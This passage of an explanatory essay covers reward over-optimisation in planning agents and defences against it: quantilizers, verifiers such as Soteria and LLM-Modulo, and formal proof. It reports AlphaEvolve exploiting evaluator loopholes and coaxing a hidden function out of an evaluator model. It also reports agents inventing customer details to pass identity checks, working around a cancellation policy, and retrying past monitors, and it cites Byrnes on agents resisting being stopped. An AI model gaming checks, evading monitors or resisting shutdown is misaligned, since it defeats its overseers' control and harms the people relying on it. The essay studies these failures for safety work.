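and it equals this amount if no two outputs ever tie. To see why, describe each output by the fraction $u$ of the reference distribution that scores below it. A random output has a $u$ spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of $n$ has the density $nu^{n-1}$, and the average logarithm of that density is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. The limit is 1.40 for the best of 10 and 5.91 for the best of 1,000, so a hundredfold increase in candidates moves the agent only about four times as far from the language model.

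Tree search moves away from the language model much faster than best-of-$n$ does, because it also scores unfinished plans. Suppose a plan has eight steps, and at each step the language model proposes ten continuations and the agent keeps the one with the highest score. This takes only 80 evaluations, but it can multiply the probability of a particular plan by up to $10^8$, and the limit on the divergence rises to $8 \times 1.40 = 11.2$. Best-of-$n$ would need 100 million complete plans to reach the same factor. Scoring is also harder, because it requires predicting how a half-written plan will turn out, and any error in a partial plan's favour at one step determines which plans the agent considers at the next. Programs that keep several branches open can search even more widely.

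### Measuring over-optimisation

In the standard experiment, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, 2022) used one large reward model, the "gold" model, to measure true quality because human judges would have been too expensive. They trained smaller proxy models on its judgements, optimised a language model's outputs against a proxy, and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score first rose and then fell as optimisation continued.

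With $d$ as the square root of the divergence from the original model, their formula for reinforcement learning, as *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) restates it, is

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $R$ is the gain in gold score, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the size of the proxy and its training data. The gain peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and is back to zero at $e$ times that distance, or about 7.4 times the divergence. Reinforcement learning used up more divergence than best-of-$n$ both to improve the gold score and to over-optimise it. A larger language model performed better overall but over-optimised by about the same amount.

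The 2024 paper found that the same formula fits methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate scorer. Training can therefore cause the same problem in an agent that is a language model alone.

More recently, Khalaf and colleagues studied search at inference time. They proved that for a broad class of methods, including best-of-$n$, the true reward has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger. They call over-optimisation inevitable, but their theorem allows the true reward to rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. Which one occurs depends on how the proxy relates to the true reward.

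They tested this with 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts, written by a small language model and rated by even smaller proxies. Where true reward rose and then fell, they could find the best number of candidates. Where the proxy always conflicted with the true reward, it was best to ignore the proxy and use the language model's ordinary output. In a separate test, they made the proxy wrong only on the 5% of responses that it rated highest. From around 50 candidates, a softer rule that favours high scores but doesn't always take the maximum gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-$n$.

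The paper also derives a condition for when to stop strengthening the softer rule. Selection has gone far enough when, among the outputs the agent would now choose, a higher score no longer goes with a higher true value. Checking this requires a sample of true rewards, which people lack for new and unusual plans.

Better scorers postpone the decline, but they require much more data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tested them on 8,192 responses per prompt. The maximum gain in gold reward achievable with each proxy grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. This 500-fold increase in comparisons raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40%. The gold rewards also departed from a normal distribution, especially at the extremes, so the reassuring calculation with normal errors is a poor guide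 to the plans that a large search selects.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that combining several reward models reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, presumably because the models share some mistakes. It proposes pessimism, which means lowering scores where they are least trustworthy. Pessimism can be added to an existing scorer without retraining it.

### Loopholes that AlphaEvolve found

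Hand-written evaluators also have loopholes. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, combines a language model with an evolutionary search. The language model writes variations on the best programs so far, an evaluator runs and scores each one, and the highest scorers become the starting point for the next round. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports applying AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. The system matched the best known result on most of them and improved on several, but it also exploited flaws in the evaluator, which the paper calls a "cheating phenomenon".

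In the first problem Georgiev and colleagues tried, AlphaEvolve had to suggest a function that scored well on a certain inequality. The evaluator estimated the integrals numerically, which works well for ordinary functions. But AlphaEvolve always found a highly irregular function whose integrals the numerical method estimated wrongly, producing impossibly high scores. Georgiev and colleagues say they would now allow only step functions with bounded values and fixed step sizes. This fix leaves the scoring unchanged and restricts the candidates to functions the evaluator can measure properly.

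Another problem was to find the fewest triangles a graph can contain for each possible number of edges. AlphaEvolve supplied 100 graphs, each giving one point on a chart. The evaluator joined the points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, and a smaller area scored better. The true boundary bulges upward in places, so a straight line between two achievable points can pass below it, through values that no graph can have. AlphaEvolve placed its points to exploit these gaps as much as possible, and its area came out smaller than the proven minimum. Georgiev and colleagues replaced the straight lines with limits on how steeply the true curve can rise, and the search then converged on the correct answer.

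The researchers anticipated some loopholes before running the search. When they asked for a polygon with many equidistant corners, they divided the error by the square of the shortest side so that AlphaEvolve could not gain by moving corners very close together. For a problem about cylinders that all touch each other, they required the contacts to lie inside a fixed cube, because AlphaEvolve could otherwise exploit rounding errors by making the cylinders nearly parallel. In another problem, they compared a fast evaluator using ordinary computer arithmetic, which they called "leaky", with a slower one using exact fractions. Closing such a gap makes each evaluation slower and leaves less time for searching.

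A language model inside the evaluator was also exploitable. In a guessing game, AlphaEvolve's programs could put simple questions to a cheap language model that knew a hidden function and had instructions not to reveal it. The programs found phrasings that sometimes made the model state the function, and the best ones then competed on how quickly they could do this. Georgiev and colleagues restricted the model to answering yes or no, which mostly stopped it from revealing the function, but its answers were often wrong.

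An unexpected score can also reveal a mistake by the researchers. On a problem about polynomials, AlphaEvolve looked for examples that ruled out as many values of two constants as possible. It could not rule out all the values that Georgiev and colleagues expected. Their expectation was wrong because they had overlooked one consequence of a condition in the problem.

In most of these cases, the researchers could recognise cheating because the score broke a proven bound, and they could repair the evaluator because it was a short program they had written. The cheating did no damage in the meantime. Researchers have fewer of these advantages with an agent that acts in the world, since there is no proven bound on how quickly a robot can clear a table without cheating. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), which also uses AlphaEvolve, lists designing evaluators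 whose scores "genuinely reflect the intended mathematics" among the jobs that remain with the mathematician.

### Using the proposer to restrain the search

A language model wrote every program that AlphaEvolve tested, so using one to propose candidates does not by itself prevent cheating. AlphaEvolve weakens whatever restraint the model provides by showing it the highest-scoring programs and asking for variations on them. A designer who wants the language model to restrain the search has to build the model's preferences into the rule for choosing actions.

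One such rule maximises the expected score $Q$ minus a penalty for moving away from the reference distribution:

$$\max_p \;\; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim p}[Q(a)] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,r)$$

The solution is to weight each action's reference probability by an exponential function of its score:

$$p(a) \propto r(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

When $\lambda$ is very large, the agent behaves like the language model. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, it picks the highest-scoring option. Khalaf and colleagues use the same rule, but their $\lambda$ is the inverse of this one. Meta's Diplomacy agent Cicero uses a version of the rule to choose its moves.

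An agent could put the vase on the shelf (reference probability 0.90, score 1), put it on another table (probability 0.099, score 2) or drop it (probability 0.001, score 10). Dropping it scores highly because it is fast.

| $\lambda$ | First action | Second action | Third action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.6% | 11.8% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 78.0% | 14.2% | 7.8% |
| 1 | 9.7% | 2.9% | 87.4% |

At $\lambda = 5$, the weights before normalisation are $0.90\,e^{0.2} = 1.099$, $0.099\,e^{0.4} = 0.148$ and $0.001\,e^{2} = 0.007$. Dropping the vase has a high score, but its weight is the smallest because the language model gives it a probability of only 0.001, reflecting how rarely people drop vases. At $\lambda = 1$, the third weight becomes $0.001\,e^{10} = 22.0$, much larger than the other two, although neither the scorer nor the language model has changed.

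The language model assigns the first action 900 times the probability of the third. The agent is equally likely to choose either one if the third action's score is higher by $\lambda \log 900$, or about $6.8\lambda$. The actual difference is 9, so this happens when $\lambda$ is about 1.3. If the scorer mistakenly gave the third action 100 instead of 10, the agent would choose it almost every time, even with $\lambda = 5$. The rule is therefore safe only if the scores are bounded. When they all lie within a range of width $w$, no action's probability can rise by more than a factor of $e^{w/\lambda}$.

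Khalaf and colleagues cite work by Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso showing that a divergence penalty does not prevent over-optimisation when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extremely large errors are too common. Applying the rule exactly is also impractical for free text. It is easy with a short list of actions, but free text would require a sum over every possible continuation, so real systems have to approximate it by sampling.

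### Quantilizers

A quantilizer uses only the order of the scores, not their size. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilizers as a safer alternative to agents that always maximise. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a program that is told to make money on the stock market and would do so even if it caused a crash.

The designer chooses a fraction $q$, such as 1%. The agent ranks actions by score, keeps the highest-scoring ones that together make up a share $q$ of the reference distribution, and draws one of them at random in proportion to their reference probabilities. With the three actions above and $q = 0.01$, the top 1% contains all of the third action's probability, 0.001, and 0.009 of the second's. The agent therefore chooses the third action 10% of the time and the second 90%. Raising the third action's score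 from 10 to a million would not change these probabilities.

The quantilizer's guarantee follows from the fact that keeping only a share $q$ of the distribution multiplies any action's probability by at most $1/q$. If $c(a)$ is the harm that an action does, and harm is never negative, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{r}[c]$$

The designer only needs to know that actions drawn from the reference distribution do little harm on average, not which actions are harmful or what the scorer gets wrong. Best-of-$n$ has a similar guarantee with $n$ in place of $1/q$, so the expected harm from choosing the best of 100 candidates is at most 100 times the expected harm from a single one.

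A quantilizer's bound on harm is useless if the reference distribution is not safe enough. If the language model breaks something in 2% of its plans and $q$ is 1%, the upper bound on the probability of breakage is 200%, which rules nothing out. For very severe harms, the bound can be too weak even when the language model rarely causes them. If the language model would cause a catastrophe once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with $q = 0.001$ might cause one once in a thousand, which nobody would accept. A larger $q$ gives a better bound, but the agent then does little better than the language model alone.

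Long tasks weaken the guarantee further. A quantilizer that chooses each of eight steps separately with $q = 0.1$ can multiply the probability of a sequence by $10^8$, as in the tree search above. Applying the rule once to whole plans avoids this, but the agent must then commit to a plan before it sees how the first steps turn out. The bound can also fail to cover harm that arises only when many agents act alike. For example, a risky order that may be harmless from one trader could crash the market if thousands of identical programs placed it.

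Both the exponential rule and the quantilizer depend on the language model assigning low probability to harmful actions. If an attacker's text raises the probability of dropping vases in the model's reference distribution, both methods give less protection against it.

### LeCun and Byrnes on built-in objectives

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued for agents that choose every action by planning towards explicit objectives. His 2022 position paper, "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence", sketches the design, and LeCun (2023) calls such agents "objective-driven AI systems". A world model predicts the consequences of possible actions, a cost module rates the predicted states, and the agent searches for the actions with the lowest cost. One part of the cost module, the intrinsic cost, is hard-wired and includes drives such as curiosity, avoiding damage, and finding human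 pain unpleasant. A second part, the critic, learns to predict future intrinsic cost.

LeCun argues that such agents are "controllable and steerable" and safer by construction, because everything they do serves objectives their designers built in. He says the intrinsic cost must be immutable, so that the agent cannot drift towards bad behaviour.

In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), Steven Byrnes accepts that the architecture could lead to controllable and kind AI, but only if somebody works out what to put in the intrinsic cost, which LeCun's paper covers in a few phrases. Some of the drives LeCun suggests seem to make the agent harder to control. An agent that wants to avoid running out of power has a reason to make sure that people can't stop it from recharging. Removing that drive would not be enough, because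 almost any strong aim, even designing a better solar cell, gives an agent some reason to keep running and gather resources.

The argument about kindness is closer to the theory of over-optimisation. Byrnes imagines that people label video frames by whether the humans in them are happy, in pain or praising the robot, and that developers train a neural network on these labels, freeze it and build it into the intrinsic cost. An agent could then get an excellent rating by keeping people drugged so that they constantly thank it. It might also discover that certain video textures make the network produce absurdly high ratings, and spend its time making such videos.

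The network and the critic both have to judge situations unlike those they learned from. The planner makes this worse because it searches for the plan they rate best, which may be one they rate highly by mistake. Byrnes therefore describes the agent as an adversary of its own cost module. Making the module immutable prevents the agent from changing the objective but also preserves any mistakes in it.

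Some readers objected that the cost module would see the world model's internal summary of a scene rather than raw video. Byrnes replied that this might make labelling harder, because people would have to judge variables they cannot read. Another response, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, suggests changes to the architecture that might meet the objections.

LeCun is right that a fixed, separate objective is easier to find, inspect and replace than a disposition spread through a network's weights. This helped the mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve to see loopholes in their evaluator and close them. But they closed most loopholes only after the search had found them, and Byrnes's reply concerns agents powerful enough that the first exploit could be disastrous. An explicit objective can still be wrong, so having one does not justify calling these agents safe by construction.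 The argument that search exploits flawed objectives applies less strongly to a small planner with a readable PDDL goal, because it has no neural network whose errors the search could exploit and few actions with which to exploit an omission.

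## Checking plans against rules and a model of the world

A verifier accepts or rejects a plan without scoring it, so an agent gains nothing by searching for higher-rated plans. The agent can still get a bad plan accepted if the rules are too loose, as AlphaEvolve's evaluators sometimes were. The protection a verifier gives depends on its rules and on the model of the world it uses to predict what a plan will do.

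### The LLM-Modulo loop

In the LLM-Modulo scheme that Kambhampati and colleagues proposed, a language model writes plans and separate programs, called critics, check them. Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, built the loop and tested it. It works as follows:

1. A program combines the user's request with instructions and worked examples, and sends them to the language model.
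2. The model writes a complete plan.
3. A format critic checks that other programs can read the plan.
4. Further critics check its content. For a trip through several cities, one checks the length of each stay, another checks that the flights exist, and another checks that the traveller is in the right city for each event.
5. If any critic finds a fault, a controller sends the model the original request, its last plan and the list of faults, and the model tries again.
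6. The system releases a plan only when every critic accepts it. After ten rounds without success, it gives up.

Gundawar and colleagues tested this on 180 travel requests and 3,600 scheduling tasks. The models they used are now old, so the scores mainly show how much the loop improved a weak planner's results.

| Task | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o in the loop | Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the loop |
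|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning travel in detail | 8.3% | 23.9% | 4.4% | 25.0% |
| Ordering a trip through several cities | 3.4% | 40.0% | 39.4% | 47.0% |
| Meeting friends around a city | 49.1% | 59.8% | 57.1% | 69.5% |
| Finding a time for a meeting | 56.1% | 83.3% | 72.9% | 88.8% |

Most of the detailed travel requests ended without a plan because the critics rejected all ten of the model's attempts. Of the 200 hardest trips, which had ten cities each, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 8 alone and 15 in the loop with the critics.

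Gundawar and colleagues describe every plan that leaves the loop as guaranteed correct. The guarantee is that the plan satisfies the critics, for which they used the benchmarks' own checking code. In the meeting-friends task, the aim was to see as many people as possible, but the only critic of the plan's content checked for clashes of time and place. A plan could pass and still leave out friends the traveller had time to see.

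The critics have to be separate from the model because a language model's judgement of its own plan is not guaranteed to be correct. Kambhampati and colleagues report that when GPT-4 checked its own solutions to puzzles similar to map colouring, the results were worse than with no checking, because it failed to recognise correct answers and replaced them. Newer models are better critics, but they still miss some faults. Dantas and colleagues cite a study in which language-model judges found up to 90% of the faults in household plans. A language model can still help to write the critics. GPT-4-Turbo wrote critics that worked as well as the benchmarks' own after small fixes to their syntax and function calls. People can read and test these programs before relying on them, and the programs' rules then stay fixed.

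### Soteria

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) presents a fuller version of this design for agents that use software tools to handle airline bookings, shop orders and files. Soteria checks the plan before the agent acts and each action as the agent carries it out.

Its specifications are of two kinds. A tool contract gives the precondition and postcondition of one tool, much like a PDDL action. A payment tool, for example, may require a positive amount and guarantee that it returns a confirmation number. A policy rule covers a whole sequence of tool calls. One airline rule forbids cancelling a reservation unless the agent has first checked that the passenger has not already flown part of it:

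$$\forall c \in \text{Cancel}\;\; \exists c' \in \text{CheckNotFlown}:\;\; c' \prec c \;\wedge\; c'.\text{id} = c.\text{id} \;\wedge\; c'.\text{result} = \text{true}$$

In words, every cancellation $c$ must come after a check $c'$ that confirmed no flight on the same reservation has been flown. A language model drafts the contracts and rules from the company's policy document. People then go through the document clause by clause, correcting the draft and adding what is missing. This took a few hours for each of three benchmarks and produced 98 policy rules in all.

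Before Soteria acts, its language model writes a plan in a small programming language that allows branches, such as "cancel if the booking is less than 24 hours old, otherwise decline". Dafny, an automatic program verifier, checks that every tool call meets its precondition, that the plan cannot get stuck halfway, and that every path through it obeys every policy rule. A plan would fail if it confirmed that a booking was recent enough and then cancelled it without checking whether the passenger had flown. When a plan fails, the model receives a description of the fault and can try again up to eight times. If no version passes completely, Soteria continues with the best partly verified plan.

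During execution, a monitor checks each call the model proposes by adding it to the record of earlier calls and testing whether the longer record would break a rule. If it would, the monitor blocks the call and sends the model the reason and the remaining steps of the plan. After a permitted call runs, the monitor compares its result with the tool's contract. A mismatch stops the whole task, because it means the contract that the proof relied on described the tool incorrectly.

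He and colleagues tested Soteria with four language models on 207 tasks. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable of the four, which newer models have since overtaken:

| Benchmark | Agent | Tasks completed | Completed without breaking a rule | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | No checks | 64.0% | 52.0% | $0.32 |
| Airline | Soteria | 88.0% | 88.0% | $0.80 |
| Retail | No checks | 53.5% | 46.5% | $0.37 |
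| Retail | Soteria | 90.4% | 90.4% | $0.64 |
| Files and documents | No checks | 30.2% | 11.6% | $0.97 |
| Files and documents | Soteria | 18.6% | 18.6% | $0.43 |

Soteria broke no rule with any model on any benchmark. The four alternatives, three of which also used a guardrail, each followed the rules in at most 93% of tasks. Soteria costs more in conversations because it writes a new plan at every turn, but less on the file tasks, where one plan is enough and the agent wastes fewer steps.

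Much of the improvement on retail tasks has little to do with safety. Without a plan, Opus often collected all the information it needed and then handed the customer to a human instead of making the exchange. The gain in completed tasks is also less certain than it appears in the table. Over five runs of the airline tasks, with a smaller model and only three planning retries, Soteria completed an average of 50.8% of tasks without a violation, compared with 48.0% for AgentSpec, which checks rules during execution but has no verified plan. The confidence intervals overlap.

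The absence of violations is much more robust, and it comes from the monitor. When He and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini plans that had been through verification but switched off the monitor, the model still broke a rule in one in five airline tasks. Some of the plans had not passed every check, and the model could depart from a plan while carrying it out.

However, a "violation" in these tests means breaking one of the rules that the monitor enforces, so a monitor that works properly will always score 100%. The score doesn't measure whether those rules capture the airline's policy. He and colleagues had to correct some wrongly encoded rules and add missing ones while they audited the results. In one run without checks, the agent upgraded a reservation to business class to make it eligible for cancellation, a workaround that the policy did not permit. The formal cancellation rule accepts business-class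 reservations regardless of how they became business class, so blocking this workaround would require another rule.

### Checks for household robots

Bui, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, built a much lighter verifier for household robots. It uses about 250 lines of code to list what each action requires and changes. For instance, the robot must have found an object and have an empty hand before it picks the object up, and a container must be open before the robot can put anything inside. A language model divides the task into sub-goals and writes the steps for each. If a step fails the check or fails during execution, the model rewrites only the remaining steps for that sub-goal.

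In simulated homes, the verifier blocked 206 actions across 38 tasks and four language models. For a planner that writes its whole plan in one go, the share of steps that the simulator accepted rose by 10.7 percentage points. The gains for more structured planners were smaller and not statistically significant. Two people compared results without knowing which planner had produced them, and judged that SAGE achieved the task in 53% of cases, against 40% for the planner that writes its plan in one go. Checking a plan takes 0.008 milliseconds, but SAGE as a whole uses about seven times as many tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) as planning in one go.

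On a separate benchmark with its own scoring, the verifier removed redundant steps, but plans did not achieve their goals more often. Checking preconditions makes a plan easier to carry out but does not bring it closer to what the user wanted.

*SafeInferCom* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) moves the check into the model's written reasoning. When the model writes a word such as "wait" or "alternatively", the system pauses it and has it write out, in a side branch, the plan implied by its reasoning so far. A standard PDDL verifier tests this draft. If the draft is valid, the system stops and uses it. If the draft is executable but incomplete, the model continues from where it paused. If an action is impossible or breaks a rule, the system gives the model an explanation, and after the same fault at three checks in a row, it instructs the model to rethink the whole plan.

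Stopping at a valid draft is useful because models sometimes find a good plan and then discard it. In a lift-scheduling domain, 84% of the failed plans from the largest model tested came after a valid draft. On 500 tasks from five classical domains, that model solved 82.8% alone and 93.2% with SafeInferCom. It solved 92.6% with LLM-Modulo's method, which checks only finished plans and returns the faults to the model. Checking drafts instead of finished plans therefore made little difference, but doing both raised success to 98.4% and took slightly less time on average than the model planning alone.

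A classical planner solved all 500 tasks. Xu and colleagues think their method is more useful where a program can check plans but no ready-made planner exists. In one such setting, a household simulator, a medium-sized model's success rate rose from 20% to 59%, or 69% with both kinds of check, while token use rose more than sixfold.

In both sets of tests, an "unsafe" action is usually one whose preconditions do not hold, such as taking a potato out of a closed fridge. A robot that tries this mostly wastes time. A check on preconditions still allows the robot to drop a vase, because that action is possible.

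### What acceptance proves

Let $D$ be the written description of the world, $I$ the starting state, and $\varphi$ the rules. Let $\tau_D(\pi, I)$ be the sequence of states that the description predicts for plan $\pi$. If the verifier has no bugs, then

$$\text{accept}(\pi) \;\Rightarrow\; \tau_D(\pi, I) \text{ satisfies } \varphi$$

The owner cares about the sequence of states in the actual house. For the rules to hold there too, the prediction has to be right about every fact they mention. Xu and colleagues say that their system's guarantee does not cover mistakes in interpreting the task, omissions from the description, or failures of perception and physical execution.

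Suppose the owner of the household robot adds a rule that nothing may ever break:

$$\mathbf{G}\,\neg\,\text{broken}(x) \quad \text{for every object } x$$

This rule says exactly what the owner means. But the `drop` action that the robot uses to clear the table does not list breaking among its effects. The verifier therefore steps through the four-step plan like this:

| Step | What the description predicts | What happens in the house |
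|---|---|---|
| Pick up the plate | The robot holds the plate | The same |
| Drop it | The plate is on the floor, unbroken | The plate breaks |
| Pick up the vase | The robot holds the vase | The same |
| Drop it | The vase is on the floor, unbroken | The vase breaks |

The plan passes every check. A faster verifier or a formal proof would give the same answer, since nothing in the description can ever make an object broken. The remedy is to add the missing effect:

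```
:effect (and (on-floor ?thing)
             (hand-empty)
             (not (holding ?thing))
             (when (fragile ?thing) (broken ?thing)))
```

Someone has to specify which objects are fragile. If the owner lists the vase but forgets the plate, the plate counts as unbreakable in the description, and the shortest acceptable plan is to drop the plate and carry the vase to the shelf. The planner returns the seven-step plan, which carries each object to a safe surface, only if both are on the list.

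People cannot write a complete description of a whole house for a planner. Byrd, Rivera and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Natural Language Action Planning for Resilient Embodied Systems*, observe that complete descriptions are often infeasible for complex or unfamiliar environments. Their robot uses a symbolic planner for the parts of a task it can describe with certainty and a language model for the rest, and it checks the language model's actions against the known constraints. In ten real-world tasks, a four-legged robot with an arm completed all ten this way, five with a language model alone and three with a symbolic planner alone. A partial description can therefore be very useful, but it doesn't protect against the effects it omits.

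### Blocking an action and securing a task

Blocking every forbidden action does not ensure that an agent finishes its task safely, even if the rules are good and the description of the world is accurate. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah (2026) tested two fairly small open models on airline and retail tasks, with a monitor that blocked actions against company policy. The monitor stopped up to 94% of these actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and without a violation. The low safe success rates in the survey by Dantas and colleagues come from this study.

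The models sometimes invented customer details to get past an identity check, and a rule about the order of actions does not detect this. They also rarely recovered after an action was blocked. The share of these tasks they still completed properly ranged from 21% in simpler cases to almost none in complex retail tasks.

A monitor that catches most violations can still miss one when an agent makes several attempts. If it catches each violation independently with 94% probability and the agent attempts ten during a task, the chance that it catches all ten is $0.94^{10}$, or about 54%, which leaves a 46% chance that at least one gets through. An agent that keeps looking for another way after being blocked makes more attempts, so the monitor is more likely to miss one.

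Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of Sah's figures as "Very Low", their lowest rating, because they come from one study of one benchmark and have no confidence intervals. Results on two other benchmarks support the same conclusion. On one, the best agent completed fewer than 40% of tasks while obeying every safety constraint. On the other, an agent designed for safety reduced the gap considerably, so the problem depends partly on how developers build the agent.

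The survey suggests, without testing the idea, that models recover poorly because their training included few blocked actions. On this account, a block puts a model in an unfamiliar situation where it is more likely to make mistakes, and each mistake makes the situation less familiar. If $\varepsilon$ is the chance of an error at each step, the expected number of mistakes over $T$ steps would normally grow in proportion to $T\varepsilon$, but it can grow in proportion to $T^2\varepsilon$ when errors compound in this way.

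If that is right, an agent needs a safe alternative as soon as an action is blocked. Agent-C, a system in the survey, replaces a forbidden tool call with a permitted one while the model is still writing it. With GPT-5, this raised compliance from 83.7% to 100% and task completion from 66.1% to 70.6%. Soteria provides an alternative for the whole task, since the verified plan shows the model what it can still do.

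A plan also makes it possible to enforce rules about what the agent must do later. Soteria, for example, has a rule that the agent must read a file back to check it after writing it. A monitor that examines one action at a time can block a write, but it cannot make the agent read the file later. Soteria can check before the agent starts that every successful path through the plan includes the reading step, and check at the end that the agent did it. The household robot needs such rules too, because turning on the stove is only safe if the robot later turns it off.

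### Rules that need judgement and memory

Some limits are hard to express as conditions on named actions. *LLM Agentic System Safety Requires Hybrid Alignment*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that certain safety aims need both a neural network and a symbolic component, meaning ordinary software such as a memory or a tool. Its example is preventing an agent from helping anyone make weapons. A language model can judge which combinations of information are dangerous, but it may not have access to what the agent told the same person in earlier sessions. A database can store that record but cannot judge whether the combined information is dangerous. The agent can therefore behave unsafely even when both parts work as designed.

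A milder example is a parent who tells the household robot to give a child no more than two sweets a day. The robot needs a language model, or something like it, to recognise that a chocolate-covered cereal bar counts as a sweet. It also needs a reliable count that carries over between conversations. The paper proposes training models to look for records like this count, and designing the records to contain what the models need.

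This is a good argument for hybrid agents, but a verifier's guarantee depends on the labels it is given. A program can prove that the robot never hands over a third item labelled "sweet". If a language model applies the labels, though, it could mislabel a sweet, and the robot could then hand over a third one. Asking the model to decide each case without a fixed count would be worse, because it could miscount the sweets as well as mislabel them.

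### Formal proof as the limiting case

Mathematics almost entirely avoids the problem of an inaccurate world model, because proofs don't depend on descriptions of how physical objects behave. Lean is a programming language and proof assistant in which people or AI systems write proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel checks every step and accepts the proof only if each one follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results. The formal statement of the theorem may still differ from what its author meant.

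Suppose someone wants a program that sorts lists of numbers, and asks for a proof that its output is always in ascending order. This Lean code meets the request:

```
def mySort (l : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem mySort_sorted (l : List Nat) :
    (mySort l).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := by
  simp [mySort]
```

The program ignores its input and returns an empty list, which is in ascending order. The proof is correct, but the theorem should also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input. Checking the proof cannot reveal this omission, because the kernel checks the proof only against the theorem as written. A person has to find it by reading the theorem and the definitions it relies on.

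Reading a formal statement is usually far less work than reading its proof, and this is the main attraction of formal methods for overseeing AI. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds David Dalrymple's programme on formal guarantees for AI. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he also pointed out that a proof has to cover every case, so an AI system cannot pass by satisfying a handful of tests, as some coding agents have done. Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan from May 2026, that as proofs become easier to produce, trust depends more on the specifications and assumptions, which people must then audit especially carefully.

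### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed extending this kind of assurance to powerful AI systems that act in the world. A "guaranteed safe" system has three components: a world model that describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The household robot has small versions of all three in its PDDL file, its rule against breakages and its plan checker.

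Dalrymple and colleagues begin with the weakness of testing. ChatGPT was evaluated for months, and users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Test results are also reliable only if future conditions resemble the test conditions. A self-driving car may drive a million miles safely, but other drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that engineers in other fields overcame similar limits through theory. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, compared with fewer than 0.4% per decade after engineers understood bridges better.

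The proposal allows for uncertainty about the world. The guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of harm, and the verifier can use several world models at once or a probability distribution over them. The world model should also cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where possible, err on the side of caution. For the robot, the model could say that after `drop`, *any* object may be broken or whole. If $R_D(s,a)$ is the set of outcomes that the description allows for action $a$ in state $s$, and the true outcome is always in that set, then a rule that holds for every allowed outcome also holds in reality. The description no longer needs a list of fragile things. However, the robot may not drop a cushion either, and a model cautious enough to cover everything that might go wrong could leave the robot with no permissible plan.

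The main objection concerns the world model. A proof gives a bound on harm that assumes the model is right, so the overall risk satisfies

$$P(\text{harm}) \;\le\; P(\text{harm} \mid \text{model right}) + P(\text{model wrong})$$

If the proof limits the probability of harm to one in a million but there is a 1% chance that the model omits something important, the overall guarantee can only limit that probability to about 1%. Using several models helps only if they don't share the same omission. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works that does not address the programme directly, concludes that accurate predictions alone do not establish that a world model is safe to use. Errors can enter through observations, memory, predicted consequences or the evaluation of outcomes, lead to unsafe decisions, and persist when the model updates itself. A model could predict nearly everything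 in a house correctly and still be wrong about falling vases.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn their world models from experience and build a symbolic version that verifiers can analyse, with a way to measure the error between the two. This might reduce how much people have to write by hand, and it would replace an unknown error with an estimate. Parts of the approach succeeded in earlier work that the paper cites. The estimate would be least reliable in situations unlike the agent's past experience, where a guarantee would be most valuable.

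Testing also depends on assumptions about the world, and often leaves them unstated. A formal model at least makes them explicit, so other people can check them for mistakes. The approach is most convincing where the relevant world is small and well understood, as with a piece of software or an electronic circuit. It is much less convincing for a general-purpose agent dealing with people, where even the definition of harm is disputed. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that neither harm nor causation is easy to formalise in general.

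ARIA's programme has moved towards the better-understood cases. Its 2024 plan was to show that AI could work under mathematical guarantees in critical industries, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verifying "gatekeeper". In the 2025 interview, Dalrymple said ARIA had cancelled a phase that would have funded a team to develop specialised AI for this purpose, because the programme expected general models to acquire many of the necessary abilities soon anyway. By May 2026 it had redirected the £18 million to tools for writing, storing and checking formal models and proofs. Ammann also wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme runs until the end of 2027 and now focuses first on cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall.

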